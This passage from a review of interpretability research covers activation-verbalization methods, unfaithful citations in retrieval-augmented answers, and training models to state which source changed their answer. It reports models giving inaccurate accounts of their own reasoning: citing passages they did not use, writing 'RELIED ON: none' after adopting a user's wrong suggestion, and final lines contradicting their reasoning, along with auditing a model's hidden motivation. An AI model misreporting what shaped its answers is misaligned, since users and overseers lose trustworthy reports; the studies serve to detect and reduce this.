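Even a perfect check would show only that the text agrees with the scores. Suppose two passages both place the club in Ankara. When occlusion hides one at a time, the answer stays the same, so both passages score close to zero. The description "Neither passage had much influence on the answer" matches those scores, but the answer may depend entirely on the two passages together. In the known-source tests by Sun and colleagues, integrated gradients were good at finding the answer word but poor at indicating which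 source the model had used. An accurate description of the scores repeats such faults in a form that is easier to believe than a heatmap.

The share of verified claims doesn't count omissions either. An explanation could contain five true claims about minor words and never mention the word with the highest score. Reporting coverage alongside the verified share would reveal such omissions.

Eidt and Feldhus tested whether the model's output depended on the circuits. Removing the features and paths that ELIA had identified changed the probability of the output much more than removing random ones. They report no such test for the attribution heatmaps.

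Using Qwen as writer, claim extractor and judge carries a further risk, because it will probably approve the same kinds of causal stories that it writes. Eidt and Feldhus acknowledge this circularity and try to limit it with comparisons done by a program, fixed rules for the judge, and settings that make its output repeatable. The comparisons are a real safeguard, but repeatable settings are not, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Any claim that Qwen fails to extract also goes unchecked. Using a different model as judge would make the test more independent, and having people check a sample of claims would give an estimate of its error rate.

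Eighteen undergraduate computer science students tried ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the system lowered the barriers for beginners. But scores were so high in every group that the questions could hardly have revealed a difference. There was no comparison group without the written explanations, and participants often relied on the person running the session for context. The students rated the attribution page lower than the other two, and its heatmap got the study's lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5, which fits the original reason for describing heatmaps in words.

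### Translating activations into text

Attribution scores summarise a computation in one number per word. Other methods use a second language model to translate activations, the vectors that a model computes at each position, into text. This could reveal more than any score, for instance that the model had selected "Ankara" before writing it. However, the second model has a large store of knowledge of its own.

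*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether translations produced by two methods contain anything that couldn't be worked out from the input text. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a model while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". LIT trains a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. On a common benchmark of facts, such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64% of questions correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the input text instead of activations, so success on this benchmark is not evidence that a method reads the target model's internal state.

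Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, attributes such as country and favourite food fitted the person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, its accuracy fell to 3%. The translators' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned, which suggests that the translators were guessing from the names. With wholly invented attributes, both methods scored zero.

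They also did the reverse, giving the translator knowledge of invented people that the target model lacked. A faithful translation should then have scored zero, but LIT was right in 12% to 45% of cases and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses. Even so, the target model had never encountered the invented attributes, so they can only have come from the translator. In the Newport County case, a translator that remembers where the club is based might write "Newport" even though the model had taken "Ankara" from the passage.

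When both models had learned about the invented people, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations did about as well as LIT. This counts partly in the translators' favour, because the facts may have been hard to read from those activations by any method. All the experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, add a test of the text. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, a verbalizer writes a text z about an activation h, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

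‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The researchers point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or to have any relation in meaning to the activation. What keeps it readable is that both modules first learn from ordinary summaries, and that training penalises drifting too far.

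Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe its role wrongly. If the verbalizer always writes "distrusts the Santiago passage" for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild that activation from the phrase, whether or not the description is true. As in ELIA, the writer and the checker are not independent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore distinguishes the score from a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer from the score under an independent one.

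The explanations can contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an autoencoder may name a king whom the text never mentions, although it usually gets the general theme right. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the method on three open models and found that such inventions became more common as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more useful to an independent model that made predictions from them, so an explanation can become more informative even as it becomes less accurate.

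In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce invented content by splitting the task. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate, unmodified model answers questions about the reconstruction. This approach beat the strongest competing method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and by up to 9.3 points at recovering details. People can inspect the reconstruction, but it is a reconstruction of the input, which the user of a question-answering system already has.

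The best evidence that these texts can reflect what a model does comes from an intervention experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the autoencoder's text mentioned rabbits before the model had written the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in that text to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

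Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that false claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check than invented details about the input, which are easy to catch by rereading it. The company's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the texts, which can suggest what to investigate, and try to confirm them by other methods. In a test where an automated auditor had to discover a model's hidden motivation without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it.

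Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for such tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

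## Experiments on how and why models cite passages

If a model answers "The club has its headquarters in Ankara [2]", the user will take the inline citation to mean that the statement came from passage 2. But the model generates the citation in the same way as any other word, so the citation may not reflect how the model used the passage.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the answer, and faithful if the passage also influenced the answer. A model that post-rationalises answers from memory and then searches for a passage to cite, which may or may not support the answer. Suppose one passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model answering from memory might cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader could spot that error, but if the model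 cited the first passage instead, the reader could not tell that the citation was post-rationalised.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Their citations are unfaithful by design, because the documents cannot have influenced the answer. If a model receives the passages first and cites them as it answers, its citations could be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

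Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for faithful citations. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant text, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### Planting a phrase in another passage

Their experiment tests the second condition. It used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model received five passages for each question from Natural Questions and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then appended a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. The model answered again with the altered passage among its sources, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that passage for the phrase.

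In the Newport County case, this would mean adding just the word "Ankara" to the end of the Santiago passage. The addition contains no information about the club. If the model then cited the Santiago passage for the club's headquarters, it would probably be matching words.

Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. All three kinds of passage contained the phrase, so word matching is probably not the whole mechanism. The passage also seems to need some relevance to the question.

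The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This figure comes from passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, rather than from ordinary citations. It also seems to cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If so, the model cited the altered passage in at most about 40% of all such runs. The count also includes answers in which the model kept its original citation, and Command R+ can attach several markers to one phrase. A model that writes "Ankara [1, 2]" may have used passage 2 and added an unnecessary citation to passage 1.

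The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model might take "Ankara" from the club passage and then match the word to both passages. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change which text the model relies on.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

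| Questions | Words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

These percentages are what remains after subtracting the control. The control matters most for a third variant, which alters a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cites the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time when markers anywhere in the new answer count, but the control rate is 100% because the researchers chose the passage for being cited. When only markers on the matching sentence count, the figure is 11% to 20%.

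Several differences could explain why 14% is so far below 57%. Qwen had to put exactly one citation on each sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted all cases, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. Excluding these would raise the 14% to roughly 23% at most, so this explains only a small part of the gap. The models and the length of the planted phrases also differed.

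Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions in the cases they flagged. It was told to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words. They did not check any of the cases by hand. This explanation is more plausible for their four-word phrases than for Wallat and colleagues' shorter ones, because "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer when the passage also mentions the Joker.

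They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably better than the original model, although the experiment probably could not have detected differences much smaller than 7 percentage points.

### Answers that contradict the cited passage

*Cited but Unused* tests the first condition and so addresses whether the answer came from memory, which planting leaves open. The researchers take a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of those passages.

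Llama-3.1-8B kept its original number in 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify. For Qwen2.5 models, the share rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. Llama attached a citation to 94% of the answers it gave from memory and to 98% of those it took from the passages. A user therefore learns almost nothing from a citation about whether the answer came from memory or from the passages.

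The rates depend heavily on the edit. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a year by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well. An early version of the experiment left the original year in the passage titles, where the model could still read it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

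A model that can answer from memory doesn't necessarily do so and then post-rationalise. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it still followed the edited passage.

The citations for answers from memory are incorrect as well as unfaithful, because the cited passages give a different number, but automatic checks of whether the passages supported the answer detected them no better than chance. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That cannot be the explanation here, because none of the 35 passages or sets of passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for such answers contained the number it gave. The checks more likely missed a single changed figure. In ordinary use, the passage would usually agree with the model's memory, so even a perfect check would find nothing wrong.

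### Copying activations between two runs

These experiments change the input and observe the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce the citation. Heuss also co-authored the study by Wallat and colleagues.

The experiments used activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour and saves its activations, then repeats one run with a single activation replaced by the corresponding one from the other run. If the behaviour changes, the replaced activation contained something that affects that behaviour.

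Both runs use the same question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. In the relevant run, the prompt includes the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the irrelevant run, it includes a sentence with the same structure about something else. The instructions tell the model to cite a relevant document with "[1]" and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. The prompt also includes the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is". After naming the city, the model therefore has to produce either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

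The researchers subtract the raw score of the full stop from that of the bracket. The effect of a patch on the irrelevant run is then

effect = (patched difference − irrelevant difference) / (relevant difference − irrelevant difference)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the relevant run and −2 in the irrelevant one, and a patch raises the −2 to 1. The effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the tendency to cite. Copying an activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant one tests whether it can cause a citation, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether citing requires it.

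### From matching names to a decision

Van Dort and Heuss describe a process that begins with matching names. In the first layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, adds information to the vector for "Uganda" in the document. Later steps pass this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet replacing the activation at this one word can restore or prevent the citation. The activation seems to record that the same name has already appeared in the document.

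Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 20 then process this signal. Corrupting a single head, the eighth in layer 15 by the paper's numbering, removed over 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a logical AND, where every condition must hold to produce the result.

In the last stage, the signals combine at the final word of the answer, where later components raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop. The boundary between the middle and last stages is loose, since one of the paper's examples of a late component is in layer 16, which is within the range it gives for the middle stage. The measure also cannot distinguish a component that raises the bracket's score from one that only lowers the full stop's.

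The researchers next multiplied the outputs of the components they had found by 1.2, which restored over 90% of missed citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. Multiplying the outputs of a different selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. These results confirm that the components influence citing. Across the full set of single-fact questions, however, amplification increased correct citations but also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. It seems to make the model more likely to cite in general without improving its ability to tell when it should.

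On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, amplification by 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.001 to 0.024. The relative gain is large, but it amounts to only about 160 questions. The starting share was probably low largely because of the prompt and the strict scoring, which gave no credit for text such as "from Document 1". *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports an average citation score of 0.72 on HotpotQA for a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters. That score gives partial credit, and the model could cite at most two documents, the number each question needs.

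### Whether citing and answering run in parallel

If the model cited a document because it took its answer from that document, the vector at the answer word "Kampala" should be decisive for the citation. In the patching experiments, that vector was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model can produce the citation by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer rather than as a result of it.

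The scaling results give this some support, since the researchers could restore citations for single-fact questions with little effect on the answers. But on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64, when citations were restored. At least some of the components therefore seem to contribute to both citing and answering.

The role of the answer word is also less clear than the inference requires. The model predicts the bracket from the vector at the last word of the answer, and the paper reports a cluster of late effects there. It also describes a correct answer word as necessary but not sufficient for the citation. The weak result may therefore mean that the citation depends more on a relevance signal arriving at that position than on the identity of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they could not measure how much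 answering and citing overlap. Finding "Uganda" in the document might well be the first step of both.

The design also makes matching names an unusually good strategy, because the relevant document contains both the name and the answer, while the irrelevant one contains neither. A better test would add a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Citing that document would be much stronger evidence that the model does not check whether a document contains the answer.

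Van Dort and Heuss studied a single model with 8 billion parameters, and they applied activation patching only to questions that shared one template and gave clearly opposite results in the two runs. Activation patching identifies important points in the network but not the connections between them, so the three-stage account is partly a hypothesis about how those points work together.

### Evidence from other models

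In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined internal signals in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters as the models cited sources in long reports. They trained classifiers to distinguish citations supported by the source from unsupported ones. Correct citations tended to come with larger updates from the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers interpret as stronger recall from memory. This is evidence against the simple view that models cite badly because they rely too much on memory.

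They also conclude that the pattern changes with model size, but the evidence for this is weak. In the smaller model, the updates from attention and the feed-forward blocks pointed in more similar directions for correct citations. In the larger one, the most accurate classifier found the reverse, but the other two found the same pattern as in the smaller model. The labels also measure correctness, so a post-rationalised citation counts as a success if the source supports the claim. Recall from memory could even help the model find a source that agrees.

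In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2. When a yes/no question needed only one passage, most models with more than 3 billion parameters cited the right one almost every time. The passage did not contain the answer's wording, so these models cannot have found it by matching only the words of the answer. Matching names from the question, as van Dort and Heuss describe, would still have worked in many cases.

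All the models did worse on questions that required several passages. They usually cited the passage containing the final answer but often omitted the passages needed for earlier steps. Among correctly answered questions from one such dataset, Llama-3.1-8B cited 54.3% of the required passages and GPT-5.2 cited 87.0%. Buchmann and Gurevych count every missing passage as a failure, even if the model already had that information. This is reasonable if the purpose is to let users check the answer, but an incomplete citation may be more faithful than a complete one. In the removal tests by Hoffer and colleagues, deleting the passage for an earlier step barely changed the probability of the correct answer.

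The 2026 studies of citations from the newest commercial models also measure whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether the model used them. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a score of 0.417 for how well the cited passages supported GPT-5.5's answers to scientific questions, and concludes that the model answered mostly from memory. The score cannot establish this, because the model could also have invented the unsupported claims or taken them from passages it did not cite. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored 761,495 citations from models with web search and found that between 12.3% and 44.9% failed to match their source, depending on the model. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it is also correct, so these failure rates are minimum estimates of unfaithful citation. It is unknown how many of the remaining citations point to a page that influenced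 the answer.

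## Training models to say which source changed their answer

An inline citation does not show whether the cited passage influenced the answer, but an experimenter can find out by removing the passage and asking the question again. Several groups have used the results of such experiments to train models to state which source changed their answer, so that nobody has to repeat the experiment for every question.

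### How CREDIT labels and retrains a model

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method called CREDIT. Each training prompt contains a question and a source that points to a known answer. The source is a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, the output of a search tool or another AI system's answer. The prompt tells the model to finish with a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that names any supplied information the answer depends on, or says "none" if the model answered from its own knowledge alone.

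The researchers then have the model answer the question four more times without the source and count how many of these answers match the one the source points to.

| Original answer | Matches among the four answers without the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the source | 0 or 1 | Influential |
| Matches the source | 2 | Dropped |
| Matches the source | 3 or 4 | Non-influential |
| Differs from the source | Any number | Non-influential |

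One question was which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*. The user suggested J.R. Ewing, which is wrong, and Qwen3-8B gave that answer. Without the suggestion, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. The count of J.R. Ewing answers without the suggestion was therefore 0, so the suggestion was influential. If the model had named J.R. Ewing in three of those four answers, the suggestion would have been non-influential, because the model usually gave that answer anyway.

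The label depends on chance when the model is undecided. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the source, the example has a 5 in 16 chance of getting each label and a 6 in 16 chance of being dropped. Only about 1% to 6% of the user suggestions were dropped, so few cases were this close.

CREDIT next rewrites the final line of each training response to match its label. If a suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If a source was not influential, the line reads "RELIED ON: none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, even if they are wrong. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these edited responses.

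The *Dallas* answer came from a model that had already received this training, and its line still read "none". Zhou and colleagues call this error an omission. The opposite error is a false attribution. When asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains, the same model agreed with a user's suggestion of 32 and wrote that it would not have given this answer otherwise, but it had answered 32 all four times without the suggestion.

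### Eleven commercial models

The main score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of influential sources named + share of non-influential sources not named)

A model that always writes "none" scores ½ (0 + 1) = 0.50, and so does a model that always names the source, no matter how rare influential sources are.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct user suggestion and once with a wrong one.

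| Model | Suggestion named when influential | Suggestion named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
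| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the models rarely mention a suggestion that changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentions most suggestions whether or not they changed its answer, and GPT-5.5 tends to do the same.

Despite these scores, the models may still be able to tell which source changed their answer. When the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92% of the 40 cases where it influenced the answer and in none of the others. When they worded the same information as neutral context, the model named it almost every time, including in 96% of the cases where it had no influence. The model seems to have habits about which kinds of source to credit.

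The wording of the instruction may also matter, since "depends on" is ambiguous. An instruction that explicitly stated the removal criterion raised the score of untrained Qwen3-8B by at most 0.07 and did not help two other open models. The researchers did not test this instruction on the commercial models.

### Results after training

CREDIT raised balanced accuracy in all four open models. The last column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

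| Model | Before, 105 test questions | After, 105 test questions | After, 1,708 questions | After, 1,708 questions, agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The scores of 0.85 to 0.90 come from the smaller set. On the questions the commercial models answered, the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81, still well above 0.66.

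Even these figures make CREDIT look more useful than it is. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match needs no training, and it beats CREDIT on the larger set for both DeepSeek models (0.87 against 0.80, and 0.82 against 0.79). The rule works because a model rarely arrives at a wrong suggestion by itself, but users can already see whether an answer matches the suggestion. Among answers that do match, the rule scores 0.50 by construction, so the last column is the best measure of what CREDIT adds. The commercial models scored 0.50 to 0.66 on these answers.

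The researchers also compared CREDIT with an earlier method that trains a model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning, which users often don't see. After this training, Qwen3-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final line, which never named an influential suggestion. The results were nearly the same (0.73 and 0.50) when the training left out the model's old final lines, most of which read "none" and could have taught it to keep giving that answer.

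Models trained with CREDIT can also report an influence in their reasoning but not in their final line. Asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, a trained model adopted the wrong answer "Fidel Castro" from a tag in the prompt. It credited the tag at the end of its reasoning, but wrote "none" on the final line. When the reasoning contained a draft of that line, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of responses, up from 2% before training.

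### Retrieved passages

Zhou and colleagues tested retrieved passages using 200 science questions from FaithEval, a benchmark that pairs each question with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They did not run this test on the commercial models. Before CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 98% of influential cases and 65% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. Three training runs of CREDIT raised this to between 0.77 and 0.84. The trained models named 86% to 92% of influential passages and 21% to 38% of the others.

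The same untrained model almost never credited a user's suggestion, although it credited passages too often. Training on suggestions alone lowered balanced accuracy for passages to 0.56, and the model then named only 15% of influential passages.

Ordinary retrieval supplies several passages at once, and there is little evidence for that case. A second benchmark with real retrieved documents produced only five to eight influential cases, too few to score. The researchers also tested prompts with two conflicting sources, but the sources were suggestions, tool outputs, answers from other systems and tags. On these prompts, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. When another system's answer was the influential source, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

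The rule also removes one source at a time, so, like other single-removal tests, it misses redundant evidence. If two passages both place Newport County's headquarters in Ankara, neither counts as influential, and the correct line under the rule is "RELIED ON: none". A user would wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory.

When a source can be removed, asking the question again without it is also more accurate than asking the model whether the source changed its answer. A single extra answer without the suggestion reproduced the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this estimate is somewhat high because the extra answer was one of the four. CREDIT has the advantage of needing no extra answers after training, while the full rule would need eight for two sources.

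### Rewarding a mention when the word mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the word-insertion test into a training signal. They insert either a word or a biased hint. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions the insertion and the answer changed, or if its explanation omits the insertion and the answer stayed the same, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded explanations more likely.

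For example, the model must explain why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Inserting the word "secretly" might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model then gets no reward if its explanation still refers to generosity.

The score, φ, is the correlation between influence and mention from the correlational test, except that influence is now just whether the answer changed. Suppose 50 insertions changed the answer and 50 did not, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then

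φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.60

The balanced accuracy in this example is 0.80. Whenever half of all insertions are influential and the model mentions half of all insertions, φ is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

With random words, training raised φ to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports 0.664 and 0.607 for biased hints, but it also reports both numbers for a different experiment, where the models only answered yes or no to whether the hint had changed their answer. At least one pair is probably a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to use.

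Models trained on the yes/no question learned to detect influential insertions but still failed to mention them when explaining an answer. As with CREDIT, the researchers had to train the models on the statement that users would see.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred only weakly to the other. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on biased hints, which Cheah and colleagues read as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But this result did not replicate in Qwen3-8B, and training on hints did not transfer to random words in either model. Because only one of the four combinations of model and training type showed transfer, and that transfer was modest, the results give little support for a general rule.

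The labels may also be out of date, because the researchers computed them once, from the model before training, and training can change which insertions matter. They say in one place that the final evaluation uses the trained model's answers and in another that it uses the original model's. If the second description is right, the scores measure how well the trained model explains the original model's answers rather than its own. Mention detection is also as crude as in the original insertion test.

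Zhou and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-8B and got a balanced accuracy of only 0.51. They left out several parts of the original method, including the balance between influential and non-influential cases, so their model could earn most of the reward by never naming a source. They draw no conclusion about the original method.

### Predicting the answer without a hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) append a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and train a model to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. They also train models to describe internal features and to predict the results of activation patching.

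A trained copy of Qwen3-8B made a fully correct prediction about the original model in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, was fully correct in 58.1%, and untrained Qwen in 8.9%. Untrained Qwen predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the cases so that it changed in about half. For activation patching, trained Qwen scored 64.0% and trained Llama 54.1%.

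Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can. However, the result for hints doesn't require the model to observe its own computations, because Qwen can produce the answer it would give without the hint by simply answering the question, while Llama has to predict which mistakes Qwen would make.

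### Self-knowledge or simulation

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, makes the strongest case for self-knowledge. It turns the problem of outdated labels into a test. Suppose Qwen originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so it is trained to report that removing the hint changes the answer to B. During training its behaviour drifts, and it now answers B either way. It will still report a change if it has merely learned the labels, but will report none if its reports follow its own behaviour.

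When the model's behaviour before and after training called for different reports, the trained model's report matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% on predictions of its own refusals. Its reports favoured its current behaviour only when training also penalised the model for departing from its original answers. Without that penalty, its behaviour drifted further and its reports fitted the original model better.

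Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict. They trained a second copy of the original model on labels describing the trained model. The copy predicted the trained model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the trained model's own reports were correct about 88% of the time. In activation patching, changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the report depend on some of the same internal computations.

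In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to give arbitrary answers to nonsense questions. It then predicted how removing a hint from those questions would affect its answers with 90.5% accuracy, although its training included no reports about them. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers performed at chance, since the wording of the questions alone is not enough to make these predictions.

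Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) had published the sceptical reading a month earlier, in May. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input, and the model must represent something about its own processing instead of just carrying it out.

They found that some earlier evidence fails the first condition. In one study, models had to predict, using three levels, whether their memory or contradicting text in the prompt had the stronger internal influence. The models were right in 42% to 54% of cases, while a simple classifier that received only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right in 50% to 57%.

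CREDIT is partly open to the same objection. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. The statement therefore adds some information, but much of its content could be guessed from the question and the suggested answer. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the model's reports are accurate, not that it produces them by introspection.

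Singh and colleagues also answer Li and colleagues, arguing that a model explains itself better than another model can because it already works in its own internal format, while the other model needs a translation. The feature description results support this. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 out of 100 at describing the 8B model's features, and 74.1 when its translation layer had been trained in advance, close to the 8B model's own 76.2. The argument doesn't apply to the hint predictions, where both models receive ordinary text.

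Self-simulation is the better sceptical explanation there. A model could compute its answer without the hint and compare that with the answer it gave. If it uses the same machinery to produce its reports and its answers, the reports will automatically follow any drift in the answers. This would explain Guo and colleagues' main results and meet the first condition, but the model would not be monitoring how it had reached a particular answer. Guo and colleagues do not claim that it has metacognitive awareness.

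To separate simulation from monitoring, an experiment has to change how the model produced an answer without changing any text. Suppose a passage and the model's memory both place the club's headquarters in Newport. In half the runs, the experimenters stop every later position from attending to the passage until the model has written "Newport", then restore attention. In every run, they then ask the model whether its answer drew on the passage. Because the text is the same in both halves, a guess from the input or a fresh simulation would produce the same reports in both, and only a trace of the actual computation could make them differ.

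The experiment would need a control that blocks attention to irrelevant text, because the model might notice only that something unusual had happened. Singh and colleagues found this kind of confusion when they altered models' activations directly. Two models that could detect the alterations also reported alterations when the researchers had only prompted them to be obsessed with some topic. None of these studies combines such a control with a hidden change in how the model produces its answer while the text stays the same.

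An accurate report is useful to a user whether or not it counts as introspection. The difference matters when conditions change, because a model that judges the passage's influence by how hard a question looks will give wrong reports on easy questions where it followed the passage.

### What the labels leave out

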